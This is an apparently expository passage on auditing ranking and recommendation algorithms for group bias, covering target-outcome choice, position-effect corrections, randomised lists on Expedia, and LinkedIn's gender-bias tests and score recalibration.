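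Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band at the same enrolment rates. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

Illness is also an imperfect target. The programme is meant to help the patients who will benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but someone may be too ill to gain much from extra appointments. Cost is even further from that goal, and it consistently understates how ill Black patients are.

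### What users want and what they click on

Agan and colleagues looked on Facebook for a similar gap between a convenient outcome and the real goal. They argue that people act on prejudice more when they choose quickly, so an algorithm that learns from hasty clicks will be more biased than its users would want. Facebook's News Feed learns from quick reactions to posts, while People You May Know, which suggests friends, learns from choices that users say they think about more.

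The researchers interviewed 662 American users by video call. Participants shared their screens and rated each post from a person among the first 60 items in their feed, from 1 for posts they could skip to 7 for posts they definitely wanted to see. Interviewers noted the apparent race of each author. Among posts that a user rated equally, the feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. A study of 200 users in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups, found a gap of 1.11 places.

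They found no detectable gap for friend suggestions in either country. The comparison is a little uneven because participants rated how familiar each suggested person was, rather than how much they wanted to connect with that person.

Agan and colleagues use a benchmark test, which holds users' preferences fixed and compares the places of in-group and out-group posts. An outcome test would measure whether users want out-group posts more than in-group posts at the same place. It would probably have detected no difference, because the feed only loosely followed stated preferences. A one-standard-deviation rise in preference moved a post up by only 1.7 places out of 60, so the two groups' posts at the same place would differ very little, on average, in how much users wanted them. If average preferences are the same for both groups' posts, as they nearly were, the published figures imply a gap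 of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the sampling error even with 28,747 posts. An auditor who switches to a better outcome may find that the ranking is too weakly related to it for an outcome test to work.

The role of haste is less certain than the gap itself. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose films recommended by strangers with randomly assigned names. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender shared their race or gender, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. A second experiment, with only white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition. But in both experiments, algorithms trained on the rushed choices favoured the participants' own group more than algorithms trained on the unhurried ones.

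A third experiment gives direct evidence of the double penalty. Participants who saw the films in random order favoured their own group by 0.8 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When an algorithm trained on earlier participants' rushed choices set the order, participants favoured their own group by 4.3 points.

### Choosing a target for job recommendations

Replacing clicks with stated preferences isn't always right. A job seeker may long for a job they have no chance of getting. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ask what a recommender should predict if its purpose is to make job seekers better off. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

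p × [−log(1 − a)],

where a is the chance that they apply and p is the chance that an application gets them the job. Applying reveals only that a job seeker expects to gain something. The logarithm gives extra weight to vacancies they are almost sure to apply for, where the expected gain is larger, and p enters because they gain only if the employer hires them.

Three hypothetical vacancies show how much the choice of target matters.

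| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of being hired after applying | Chance of applying and being hired | Value (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 2.3 |
| B | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 3.2 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 2.2 |

Ranking by applications gives the order A, B, C, and ranking by hires gives C, B, A. The order B, A, C serves the job seeker best.

Bied and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their stated criteria with their predicted chance of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. In the second, an algorithm designed to approximate the ideal ranking did much better than the two original systems, but only slightly better than one based on applications. So using an imperfect target may make results only slightly worse in practice.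 However, the measure of job seekers' welfare comes from the model itself, which does not account for employers' interests or competition between applicants.

Even the ideal ranking would pass on employers' prejudice. If an employer is half as likely to hire women as men, p is half as large for women, and a recommender designed only to maximize job seekers' welfare will steer women to other employers. That spares women wasted applications but keeps them away from that employer. No choice of outcome removes this conflict, because women do have a lower chance of being hired there.

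### Checking what a score predicts

When an auditor can't observe the true goal, they can still check whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. Coston proposes a test for this based on discriminant validity, an idea from psychology. A depression questionnaire, for instance, shouldn't measure anxiety better than it measures depression. To run the test, the auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and one unacceptable outcome, such as race.

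1. Use separate data to convert the algorithm's scores into the best available predictions of each outcome, including race.
2. Measure how far each prediction is from the truth for every person, for example by log loss, a penalty that grows as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.
3. Test whether the errors for race tend to be larger than the errors for the acceptable outcomes. If they are, the algorithm passes.

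The ranking of six candidates by reply rate would fail. Its scores reveal the gender of every candidate except the tied pair, so predicting gender from them gives an average log loss of 0.23, compared with 0.61 for predicting replies. Ranking by job chance would pass with enough data, because those scores contain no information about gender.

Coston applies the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes are first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passes the test for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

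Another reason for caution here is that about 93% of the people in the data are white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives an average log loss of only 0.25, while predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades for everyone gives 0.69. Converting the scores separately for each outcome doesn't remove this difference, so even a model whose scores contained no information about race would struggle to pass. A version designed to hide race also failed, although the correlation between its scores and race was only 0.10, down from 0.39. The test is more informative when the outcomes are about equally common, or when the auditor compares each error with the error from predicting the average rate for everyone.

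### Choosing outcomes for an audit

Auditors can test a score against more than one outcome. If it passes on the outcome it was built to predict but fails on one closer to the real goal, as in the hospital case, the target is probably the problem. More data or a better model won't help, because they would only predict the wrong thing better. If the score fails on its own target, the developers have a prediction problem that they can fix without changing the target.

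Later outcomes are often closer to the goal. A job site could follow candidates from the recruiter's reply to the interview, the offer and their performance in the job. But recruiters decide who reaches each stage. Suppose an algorithm gives a score of 0.6 to a group of candidates. Among both the men and the women, half have a true chance of 0.4 of succeeding in the job and half have a chance of 0.8. Recruiters can tell the candidates apart, and they hire all of the men but only the women with a chance of 0.8. The hired men then succeed 60% of the time and the hired women 80%, and an auditor would wrongly attribute this gap to the algorithm when it came from the recruiters' higher standard for women.

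It is safer to use an outcome that exists for everyone and that the platform's users don't control. Obermeyer and colleagues could use health records because the hospital had them whether or not a patient joined the programme. A job site could give a skills test to a random sample of candidates, although the test itself might be biased.

Surveys can serve this purpose for feeds. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, using a post's features to predict how far clicks depart from those answers, and correcting every user's ranking accordingly. The method needs no data on anyone's race or religion. A platform without survey data could compare a hasty behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a more deliberate one, such as commenting, and treat the difference as a sign of bias. This assumes that the deliberate behaviour is less prejudiced, which the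 platform would have to check.

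## How position and visibility change the outcomes

Even a well-chosen outcome can mislead an auditor if the list itself affects that outcome. Outcome tests for lists assume that each candidate would have the same outcome at any position, that the auditor knows every candidate's outcome, and that no candidate's outcome depends on who else is in the list. All three assumptions often fail for online lists.

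### Correcting for a candidate's place

First place attracts clicks whoever is in it. Suppose a search engine often puts a woman first and a man second, and the women average 0.15 clicks and the men 0.12. The ranker passes the uncorrected test because the higher-ranked candidates average 0.03 more clicks. But if candidates get 1.5 times as many clicks in first place as in second, the men would have averaged 0.18 in first place, 0.03 more than the women.

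Roth and colleagues adjust the inequality for this. Suppose that moving a candidate up from place b to place a multiplies the outcome by 1 + γ. Swapping the two candidates then raises the lower one's outcome from Y_b to (1 + γ)Y_b and cuts the higher one's from Y_a to Y_a/(1 + γ). Their combined outcome changes by

γ/(1 + γ) × [(1 + γ)Y_b − Y_a].

If the ranker is unbiased, this change can't be positive on average, so

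E[Y_a − (1 + γ)Y_b | G = g] ≥ 0.

In the example, γ is 0.5 and the left side is 0.15 − 1.5 × 0.12 = −0.03, so the ranker fails. Swapping the candidates would raise their combined clicks from 0.27 to 0.28.

If every step down a list has the same proportional effect on outcomes, the auditor can multiply each outcome by 1 + γ once for every place below first and then run the ordinary test. If γ is 0.1, for example, the auditor multiplies an outcome in fifth place by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46.

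The verdict depends heavily on the multiplier γ. In the example, the ranker passes if γ is below 1.25 and fails if it is above. An auditor who doesn't know γ can at least report this threshold.

### When one multiplier doesn't fit everyone

The correction assumes that a better place multiplies everyone's clicks by the same factor. Suppose instead that first place multiplies women's clicks by 1.5 and men's by 1.2. The man would then get 0.144 clicks in first place. The corrected gap becomes 0.15 − 0.144 = 0.006, and the ranker passes the outcome test again.

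| Candidate | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Man, if his multiplier is 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Man, if his multiplier is 1.2 | 0.144 | 0.12 |

When the multipliers are unequal, which candidate gets more clicks can depend on the place. Here the woman gets more clicks than the man in first place but fewer in second. To find the order with the most total clicks, the auditor has to compare how much each candidate gains by moving from second place to first. The woman gains 0.05 and the man 0.024, so she should go first.

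The corrected test can give the wrong answer even if the auditor knows the man's multiplier exactly. Suppose a man would get 0.16 clicks in first place and 0.12 in second, while a woman would get 0.15 in first place and 0.05 in second. A ranker who puts the woman first fails the test by 0.01, because the man would get 0.01 more clicks than her in first place. But that order produces 0.27 clicks in total, compared with 0.21 if the man goes first.

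Viewers' trust in a ranking also makes a single multiplier unreliable, as Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, show. People sometimes click on a top result that doesn't suit them because they trust the site to put good results first. The chance of a click in place k is then

α_k × r + β_k,

where r is the chance that the candidate suits the viewer. The constant β_k is the chance that a viewer looks at that place and clicks on an unsuitable candidate. The multiplier α_k is how much likelier a click is when the candidate is suitable.

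Suppose every viewer looks at the candidate in first place and half also look at the one in second. Viewers click on every suitable candidate they look at, and on 10% of unsuitable candidates in first place.

| Chance of suiting the viewer | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

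An auditor who applied the middle ratio of 2.2 to everyone would make mistakes in both directions. With two equally good candidates at 0.9, the second would have a corrected outcome of 0.99 and the first 0.91, so a fair ranker would fail the test. With weak candidates the correction is too small and could hide bias. The auditor can fix this by subtracting β and then dividing by α, but needs both numbers for every place.

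### Putting lists in random order

The most direct way to measure position effects is to shuffle the list, so that strong candidates are no more likely than weak ones to come first. The travel site Expedia did this for about 30% of the hotel searches in a dataset it released for a 2013 competition. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of these shuffled searches, averaging 26 hotels each. Moving a hotel up one place raised its click rate by 0.14 percentage points on average. Moving it from the middle of the list to the top therefore added about 1.8 points, a large gain when the average click rate was 4.4%.

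The gains ranged from almost nothing to 0.25 points per place. They were larger for cheaper hotels and for hotels that were popular wherever they appeared. This pattern could still come from a common multiplier, because a factor of 1.5 would add more points to a popular hotel's click rate than to an unpopular one's. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) used the shuffled searches to fit a model with one multiplier for each place.

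Shuffling makes the list less useful. *Identifying Consumer-Welfare Changes when Online Search Platforms Change Their List* (2020) estimated that shuffled lists left Expedia's users an average of $8.84 worse off than Expedia's own ranking did. Platforms therefore either shuffle only a small share of their traffic, which limits the data, or swap two results at a time.

The Expedia data also include only searches with at least one click, which could distort the multiplier. Suppose a list has two hotels, and first place doubles each one's chance of a click. The strong hotel gets clicks 40% of the time in first place and 20% in second, while the weak one gets them 4% and 2%. If clicks on the two hotels are independent, dropping the searches with no clicks changes the rates as follows.

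| Hotel | Click rate in first place | Click rate in second place | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 97% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Weak | 17% | 5% | 3.6 |

The multipliers now look very different because most of the dropped searches had the strong hotel in second place. The distortion is probably smaller in a list of 26 hotels, but an auditor comparing two groups of unequal strength could mistake it for a real difference in position effects.

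*Sequential Search Models* (2021) notes that people who saw shuffled lists were booking further ahead, on average, than people who saw Expedia's ranking, so Expedia may not have assigned users to the two versions entirely at random. This needn't bias comparisons among the shuffled searches, but it makes their results less certain to apply to other users. Shuffled lists may also weaken users' trust in the top results, in which case position effects would be larger in ordinary lists.

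### Using experiments made for other reasons

Platforms regularly test changes to their algorithms, and these tests also move candidates up and down by chance. Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022) used such tests at LinkedIn in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*. For People You May Know, they chose an experiment in which LinkedIn had randomly assigned viewers to the old or new version of the algorithm. The new version changed how the algorithm predicted whether a candidate would accept an invitation, and how much weight it gave each of its predictions. This moved candidates around but, the researchers argue, did not directly affect how much a viewer wanted to invite them, so they could attribute differences in invitations to rank.

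Moving up one place raised a candidate's chance of an invitation by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Without using the experiment, an ordinary regression on the same data estimated an increase of only 0.5 points. The data covered candidates who had appeared on a viewer's screen, so an auditor can't remove position effects just by leaving out the candidates nobody saw.

The method assumes that every step down the list has the same effect, which can't hold for more than a few places. In the simplest version of the analysis, the chance of an invitation starts at 19% and falls by 3.8 percentage points with each place, so it would reach zero after about five places. Friedberg and colleagues also think that position effects probably differ between groups of users, but they didn't estimate the differences, which an auditor comparing men and women would need.

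Different methods can also give very different multipliers. For one advertising campaign on LinkedIn, Friedberg and colleagues found that moving up one place raised clicks by 12%. They contrast this with Hermle and Martini's finding of a 51% increase for ads moving from second place to first. Hermle and Martini compared pairs of ads with equal predicted relevance, while the 12% figure averages over many places and levels of relevance. In the example of the woman with 0.15 clicks and the man with 0.12, the ranker passes with a multiplier of 1.12 and fails with 1.51.

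Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2025), in *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms*, propose a gentler alternative to shuffling:

1. The platform randomly divides its items into two groups of about equal size and a third group that it leaves alone.
2. Half of the viewers see the first group at the top of the list and the second group at the bottom. The other half see the reverse. The third group always stays in the middle.
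3. Within each group, the items remain in order of relevance, and the platform leaves out any that are barely relevant.

The design is meant to measure the effect of changing the items in one group, for example by raising their prices. If the platform changed only the order, the same design would measure position effects, because chance decides which viewers see an item near the top. However, whole groups move together, so an item's neighbours change along with its position. The design also needs many relevant items per search, and it has been tried only in simulations based on the Expedia data.

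### Working out attention from clicks

An auditor who can't run an experiment may try to estimate position effects and candidates' appeal together from ordinary click records. A common type of model scores each position and each candidate, adds the two scores, and converts the sum into a probability of a click. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that the model can't separate the two scores if no candidate ever changes position, because adding any amount to the position's score and subtracting the same amount from the candidate's leaves the predictions unchanged.

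If the woman in the running example is always first and the man always second, their 0.15 and 0.12 clicks fit several explanations equally well. Position might have no effect, which would make the woman the stronger candidate. First place might instead multiply clicks by 1.25, which would make them equal, or by 1.5, which would make the man stronger. An auditor has to choose between these explanations using something other than the click records.

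An auditor can compare places in a ranking without seeing every candidate in every place. If one candidate appears in both first and second place, and another in both second and third, those overlaps let the auditor compare all three places. Hager and colleagues prove that similar candidates in different places can serve the same purpose, if the model assumes that similar candidates have similar appeal. That assumption is risky in an audit, because treating a woman in first place and a man with a similar profile in second as interchangeable rules out in advance the difference the auditor is looking for.

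Even with enough overlap, the model must describe viewers' behaviour correctly. If it does, the way the platform chose the order causes no bias. Otherwise, the order can make the model's errors worse, particularly when its errors about candidates are related to their positions.

Outsiders often have no click records, so they assume how attention falls down a list. If a sixth of viewers leave after the first result, the multiplier for first place is 1.2, and if a third leave, it is 1.5. These two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions in the running example. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, also found that the same ranking could look biased for or against a group depending on the assumed attention curve. They compared groups' shares of attention on a CV search engine, a dating service and a web search engine.

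One criticism of the logarithmic curve, which NDCG also uses, is that it falls too slowly. In a list of 100 results, it assigns more attention to the last eight combined than to the top result alone. A curve borrowed from another website may not fit either, because attention depends on the page's design and on the task. A recruiter with a job to fill may read dozens of CVs, while someone looking up a fact stops at the first good answer.

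### Candidates nobody saw

The test can't detect discrimination against candidates ranked so low that viewers never scroll down to them, because those candidates have no outcomes. For example, an algorithm would pass if it scored most women accurately but gave women with unusual careers such low scores that nobody saw them.

Unseen candidates can also distort comparisons among the rest, because whether viewers stop may depend on what they have already found. Suppose recruiters contact the first candidate half the time and would contact the second 40% of the time if they looked. Half of those who contact the first candidate stop there. Recruiters therefore see the second candidate in 75% of searches, and in those searches the first candidate's success rate is only 33%. An auditor who used only searches where both candidates had outcomes would find a higher success rate for the second candidate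 (40%) than for the first (33%), and would wrongly fail a fair ranker.

Counting unseen candidates as failures creates the opposite error. The second candidate's success rate falls to 30%, which widens the first candidate's lead from 10 points to 20 and could hide real bias. In this example, the auditor could get the right answer by comparing the first candidate's 50% across all searches with the second's 40% in searches where the recruiter looked at both. That works only if recruiters who stopped early would have liked the second candidate as much as those who kept looking did.

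Differences in how far viewers scroll can also mislead an auditor who has the scores. Suppose half of viewers are eager. They read every list to the end and respond to 40% of candidates with a certain score. The other half look only at the top five and respond to 20% of candidates with that score. Men with this score usually appear in the top five, where both kinds of viewer see them, so about 30% of the men seen get a response. Women with the same score mostly appear further down because their searches are more competitive. Only eager viewers see them there, so about 40% of the women seen get a response. The auditor would conclude that the algorithm underrates women, although the same viewers would have responded equally to both groups. Comparing candidates within the same list would remove this error.

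### Showing some candidates at random

The only way to learn how unseen candidates would have done is to show some of them. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn accept that predictive parity alone doesn't solve this problem. If a group has rarely used the platform, the algorithm has few outcomes for its members and gives them low scores. A highly qualified member of that group may then never be shown, in which case the low score is never corrected.

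One paper describes a hypothetical platform that ranks candidates as usual in 95% of sessions. In the other 5%, it shows some people who might be qualified but for whom it lacks data. The algorithm trains on the results, so it can learn to rank the good candidates higher in ordinary sessions. In the paper's illustration, a member's recommended connections are 75% men at first and eventually settle at 54%. The hope is that men's share would fall mainly because more women are recommended, not because fewer men are.

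How the platform chooses these people matters for an audit. If staff pick candidates they suspect are underrated, the auditor learns little about everyone else. Choosing at random solves that problem, but the men and women should also appear in the same positions, or the comparison will include position effects.

This kind of test needs a lot of data. Showing one random candidate in 5% of a million sessions would give 50,000 observations. If half of those candidates were women and about 2% of all candidates succeeded, the auditor could distinguish a gap between women's and men's success rates as small as about 0.25 percentage points from chance. That is an eighth of the overall success rate. Comparing only candidates with similar scores would leave much less data.

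Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues warn that the results may still be hard to interpret. If the share of men settles at 70%, that may reflect the share of men among qualified candidates, or the algorithm may be unable to learn from the new data about women. They suggest ranking people partly by how uncertain their scores are, so that someone who might be very good gets a chance. Another option is to raise a group's scores a little at a time and check whether its members do better than their original scores predicted.

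### When candidates affect each other

Both versions of the inequality assume that swapping two candidates doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That may be wrong if viewers compare the candidates they see. A recruiter with one vacancy may ignore a good candidate listed next to a better one, but would have contacted the same person in a weaker list. Statisticians call this interference. On LinkedIn it can also occur between viewers and candidates, since once a viewer has invited someone, that person can no longer invite the viewer. Friedberg and colleagues left such effects out of their estimates.

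Interference between hotels can nearly double the apparent effect of a price change. Habibi and colleagues simulated a price rise that would lower the booking rate by 0.05 if every hotel adopted it. When they raised prices at only a quarter of hotels and compared those with the rest, the apparent effect was −0.091, because some customers switched to cheaper hotels in the same list. This lowered bookings at the hotels with raised prices and increased them at the others. Their own design estimated the effect at −0.047, much closer to the true −0.05.

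*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) lists separate methods of correcting for the influence of surrounding results, for users' trust in the ranking, and for position effects that vary between searches. Correcting for one doesn't remove the others.

A ranking may also be designed for variety, which a weighted sum of individual outcomes can't express. Suppose a search finds two designers who both suit the same 60% of recruiters, and an engineer who suits the other 40%. If recruiters look only at the top two, putting the engineer second gives everyone a suitable candidate, while putting both designers on top would satisfy only 60%. But the engineer in second place succeeds 40% of the time, and the designer in third would succeed 60%. If the engineer is a woman and that designer is a man, an auditor with outcomes for all three would report bias against men.

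An auditor could avoid most of these problems by having the platform swap neighbours in a random sample of lists and comparing a result for the whole list, such as total clicks or the share of recruiters who found someone. This requires no multiplier and accounts for variety and interference within the list, but it requires far more data. In the first example, swapping the man and the woman adds only 0.01 clicks per list. Even ignoring clicks on everyone else, the auditor would need about 29,000 lists in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Testing the corrected inequality would take only about 2,500 lists, but the auditor would have to know already that the multiplier was 1.5.

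## LinkedIn's tests of its own algorithms

Unlike most auditors, LinkedIn's own researchers have an algorithm's scores, its candidates' outcomes and the means to run experiments. Between 2021 and 2023 they published tests for gender bias in three algorithms: InstaJobs, which notifies members about new job postings; People You May Know, which suggests contacts; and People Also Viewed, which recommends more profiles to someone reading one. A test for racial bias followed in 2026.

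The gender results for InstaJobs and People You May Know come from versions that LinkedIn has since retired, and those for People Also Viewed date from 2023. LinkedIn employees also did most of this work. Yu and Saint-Jacques worked there when they carried out the score test. Jonathan Roth, who worked with them on the test for ranked lists, was at Brown University. Everyone behind the People Also Viewed study worked for LinkedIn at the time. For privacy reasons, the charts from the score test omit the scale of the outcomes, so they show which gender did better but not by how much.

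### InstaJobs treated as a ranking

Roth and colleagues wanted to know whether their test for ranked lists gives the right answer, so they needed an algorithm whose scores they could check afterwards. They chose InstaJobs, which notifies everyone above a score threshold rather than showing a list.

For each of about 193,000 jobs, the researchers sorted the notified members by score and kept the top 11, or fewer if the algorithm had notified fewer. They then tested whether members did at least as well on average as those ranked just below them, using only the order, the genders and the outcomes. Since nobody saw these lists, a member's place in them couldn't affect the outcome.

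| Higher candidate | Lower candidate | Result across the ten pairs of neighbouring ranks | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | The man did better at all ten, significantly at eight | 0.0004 |
| Man | Woman | The man did better at all ten | 1.0 |
| Woman | Woman | No sign of a wrong order | 1.0 |
| Man | Man | No sign of a wrong order | 1.0 |
| Any | Any | All 40 comparisons together | 0.028 |

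Men ranked just below women did better than those women, so swapping them would have improved the lists. Poor sorting probably doesn't explain this, because the comparisons within each gender showed no sign of it.

The p-value for all 40 comparisons is much larger than the one for women above men. A test that uses a least-favourable critical value is expected to lose power in this way when most of the inequalities hold by a wide margin. An auditor could instead multiply the smallest of the four separate p-values by four, which is also a valid test of all 40 comparisons and gives a p-value of 0.0017.

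Roth and colleagues then compared men and women with the same score and found that the men did better, which agrees with the result from the lists. This agreement is a check of the method, but it isn't independent evidence about InstaJobs, because the researchers built the lists from those scores and used the same members' outcomes in both analyses. If men outperform women at equal scores, and neighbours in a list have similar scores, men ranked just below women will tend to outperform them too.

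The check was still useful because the test could have missed the bias if the candidates in a list of 11 were too far apart in merit, but the test detected it. Checking one algorithm with a known gap doesn't show how often the test would miss a smaller one, though. The order of these lists also affected no one, since every member in them had already received a notification. Any harm fell on men who scored just below the threshold and weren't notified.

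### Opposite errors in two algorithms

Yu and Saint-Jacques applied their regression within score deciles to InstaJobs and People You May Know. At the same score, men did better than women on InstaJobs, so that algorithm had underrated men. People You May Know had the opposite error and had underrated women. An auditor who tested only one algorithm could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about LinkedIn as a whole.

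To measure the consequences, they simulated a correction. For InstaJobs, they used the regression to predict each member's outcome from score and gender. They then kept the number of notifications for each job the same but assigned them to the members with the highest predictions. The first version of their paper reports that men would have received 17% more notifications, members of unknown gender 5% more and women 22% fewer.

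Since the total number of notifications stayed fixed, these percentages imply that women received at most about 44% of them before the correction and at most about 34% after it.

But the total outcome, which counts applications and recruiters' attention, rose by less than 1%, because the correction replaces only members near the threshold, who rarely apply for the job whatever their gender. A company that tracked only this total would barely notice a bias that had redirected about a fifth of women's notifications.

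The small gain is uncertain. Members below the threshold had received no notification, so Yu and Saint-Jacques had to predict their outcomes from those of the lowest-scoring tenth of members who had received one. They also compared predicted outcomes under the correction with actual outcomes under the original system.

For People You May Know, the researchers re-ranked the candidates viewers had seen. Women moved up by an average of 0.43 places and members of unknown gender by 0.34, while men moved down by 0.37. Whenever one candidate gains a place, another loses one, so these figures imply that men made up about half of the candidates shown.

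A later version of the paper omits the exact figures for both algorithms, and one sentence in it reverses the second result, with men moving up the list and women moving down. This contradicts the finding that the algorithm had underrated women, which both versions report and the later one repeats two sentences later. The error may come from the later version's definition of the change as the new average rank minus the old one, which gives a negative number for a group that moves up. The first version is the better source for the figures.

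A more serious doubt about the People You May Know result is that the regression accounts for a candidate's score and gender but not for their place in the list. Friedberg and colleagues found a large position effect on this feature. If women tended to appear higher up than men with the same score, perhaps because the lists they appeared in were less competitive, part of the women's lead was a position effect. InstaJobs doesn't have this problem because it sends separate notifications.

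According to the first version, LinkedIn designed and introduced a fix for the biases found in People You May Know.

### People Also Viewed

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe in much more detail how LinkedIn investigated and corrected a gap in People Also Viewed, which was the second-largest source of profile views on the site. Members it wrongly leaves out may miss useful contacts, and members it recommends too often may get spam and unwanted requests.

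The algorithm underrated women, who later formed more connections than men with the same score. The researchers report a gap of 13.3% but don't define the measure.

LinkedIn's policy was to use gender in a correction only as a last resort, so the researchers first looked for a cause. A shortage of data on women didn't seem to be the problem, since women made up 45% of the recommended members whose gender was known. They also found no unjustified features in the model. They then built a small decision tree that divided the data into eight groups according to how far outcomes differed from scores. The tree split the data mainly by the genders of the recommended member and the person whose profile the viewer was reading. This confirmed that the errors were related to gender but didn't explain why.

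The researchers next tried to close the gap without giving the model anyone's gender. A missing feature might explain the gap. If women's profiles attracted more clicks, for example, a model given each profile's chance of a click might no longer underrate women. They tested a large set of general LinkedIn features, along with two automatic ways of choosing among them, and compared the results with methods that used gender.

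| Method | Uses gender to score members? | Remaining gap | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate scores separately by gender | Yes | 0% | 66.3% |
| Add gender as a feature | Yes | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Add gender and the large set of features | Yes | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Fill in missing data with each gender's averages | Yes | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| Choose features by how far they shift predictions | No | 10.7% | 65.5% |
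| Choose features by their estimated causal role | No | 11.8% | 65.2% |
| Add the large set of features | No | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Fill in missing data with overall averages | No | 13.2% | 64.8% |
| Original model | No | 13.3% | 65.1% |

The best method that didn't use gender removed 2.6 of the gap's 13.3 points, or about a fifth. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that adding general features didn't reduce the gap, though their own figures show a slight reduction. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random success above a random failure. Adding the large set of features raised it by 1.7 points but barely changed the gap, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily treat the groups more alike.

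### How recalibration by group works

The winning method comes from DiCiccio and colleagues. It replaces each score with the average outcome of people who had that score and belong to the same group:

new score = E[Y | s, g].

Suppose women with a score of 0.20 succeed 23% of the time and men with that score succeed 19% of the time. The method changes the women's score to 0.23 and the men's to 0.19. Women and men with the same new score then succeed at the same rate, which is what predictive parity requires. The method is therefore designed to produce the offline gap of zero.

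For each group, the developer estimates the average outcome at a fixed set of scores and draws straight lines between these averages. Unlike simpler recalibration methods, this one doesn't assume that outcomes follow a particular curve or always rise with the score, but it usually needs more data.

If outcomes rise with the score within each gender, recalibration doesn't change the order of candidates within each gender. It only changes how women rank relative to men, so it can't help a strong candidate whom the algorithm scores no higher than weaker candidates of the same gender.

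When a platform ranks by a weighted total of several predictions, correcting each prediction separately may leave the total wrong. DiCiccio and colleagues solve this by correcting each prediction using all of the scores and group membership. The total then satisfies predictive parity whatever weights the platform chooses, which is useful because platforms often adjust the weights. The data required grows quickly with the number of predictions.

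An algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions, like InstaJobs, can get the same result by keeping its scores and using a different threshold for each group. The developer picks thresholds at which the marginal candidates from both groups do equally well, and can keep the total number selected the same. Raising the threshold for the overrated group is easier, because the developer already has outcomes for the people above the current one. Lowering the other threshold requires guessing how people who were never selected would have done, or selecting some of them to find out.

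### The online experiment

LinkedIn then ran an experiment in which it ranked recommendations by the original scores for some viewers and by the recalibrated scores for others. With the recalibrated scores, the gap narrowed and total profile actions, such as clicks on a recommended profile, rose by a statistically significant 2%.

Recalibration meant recommending more women, who might then receive more unwanted messages or even harassment. The researchers therefore compared how recommended members responded to viewers in the two halves of the experiment.

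| Response | Original scores | Recalibrated scores | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted a connection request | 20.3% | 23.4% | +15% |
| Men accepted a connection request | 21.9% | 25.1% | +15% |
| Women replied to a message | 31.3% | 30.6% | −2% |
| Men replied to a message | 31.1% | 30.1% | −3% |
| Women reported a request, per 100,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 | −2% |
| Men reported a request, per 100,000 | 8.3 | 9.2 | +12% |

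Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concluded that they had found no unintended consequences. Their main discussion gives only the women's figures, which support that conclusion by showing a fall in reports. The men's figures, in an appendix, show a rise. Across all members, reports rose from 7.0 to 7.6 per 100,000. These numbers are very small, and without margins of error it is impossible to say whether the change among women or men was more than chance.

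The increase in acceptances is harder to interpret. Recalibration adds women who previously ranked slightly too low to appear. That doesn't obviously explain why women's average acceptance rate rose by 15%, or why men's rose by almost exactly as much.

One possible reason is interference between the two halves of the experiment. LinkedIn divided the viewers but not the members it recommended to them, so the same woman could appear with a recalibrated score for one viewer and her original score for another. If she gets more requests from viewers who see recalibrated rankings and becomes choosier about requests from the others, acceptances fall in the original-score group, and recalibration looks better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for such effects and call it a reasonable heuristic. Measuring these effects properly would have required a specially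 designed experiment.

### Is it equal treatment to use gender?

After recalibration, a man and a woman who are identical in every feature the model uses can get different scores because of their gender. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like unequal treatment, but argue that treating people equally means giving every group scores that match real outcomes equally well. Before the correction, a woman needed better prospects than a man to get the same score. Leaving the scores uncorrected because the model did not use gender would have preserved that disadvantage.

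They don't extend this argument to every use of gender. In their example, women make up 20% of the qualified candidates in a recruiter's search. They say that showing more than 20% women would treat candidates differently because of gender and would be incompatible with equal treatment. So they judge an algorithm by whether its use of gender makes predictions more accurate or changes the result for some other reason. LinkedIn's rules for corrections accordingly exclude affirmative action, which the company leaves to separate product decisions.

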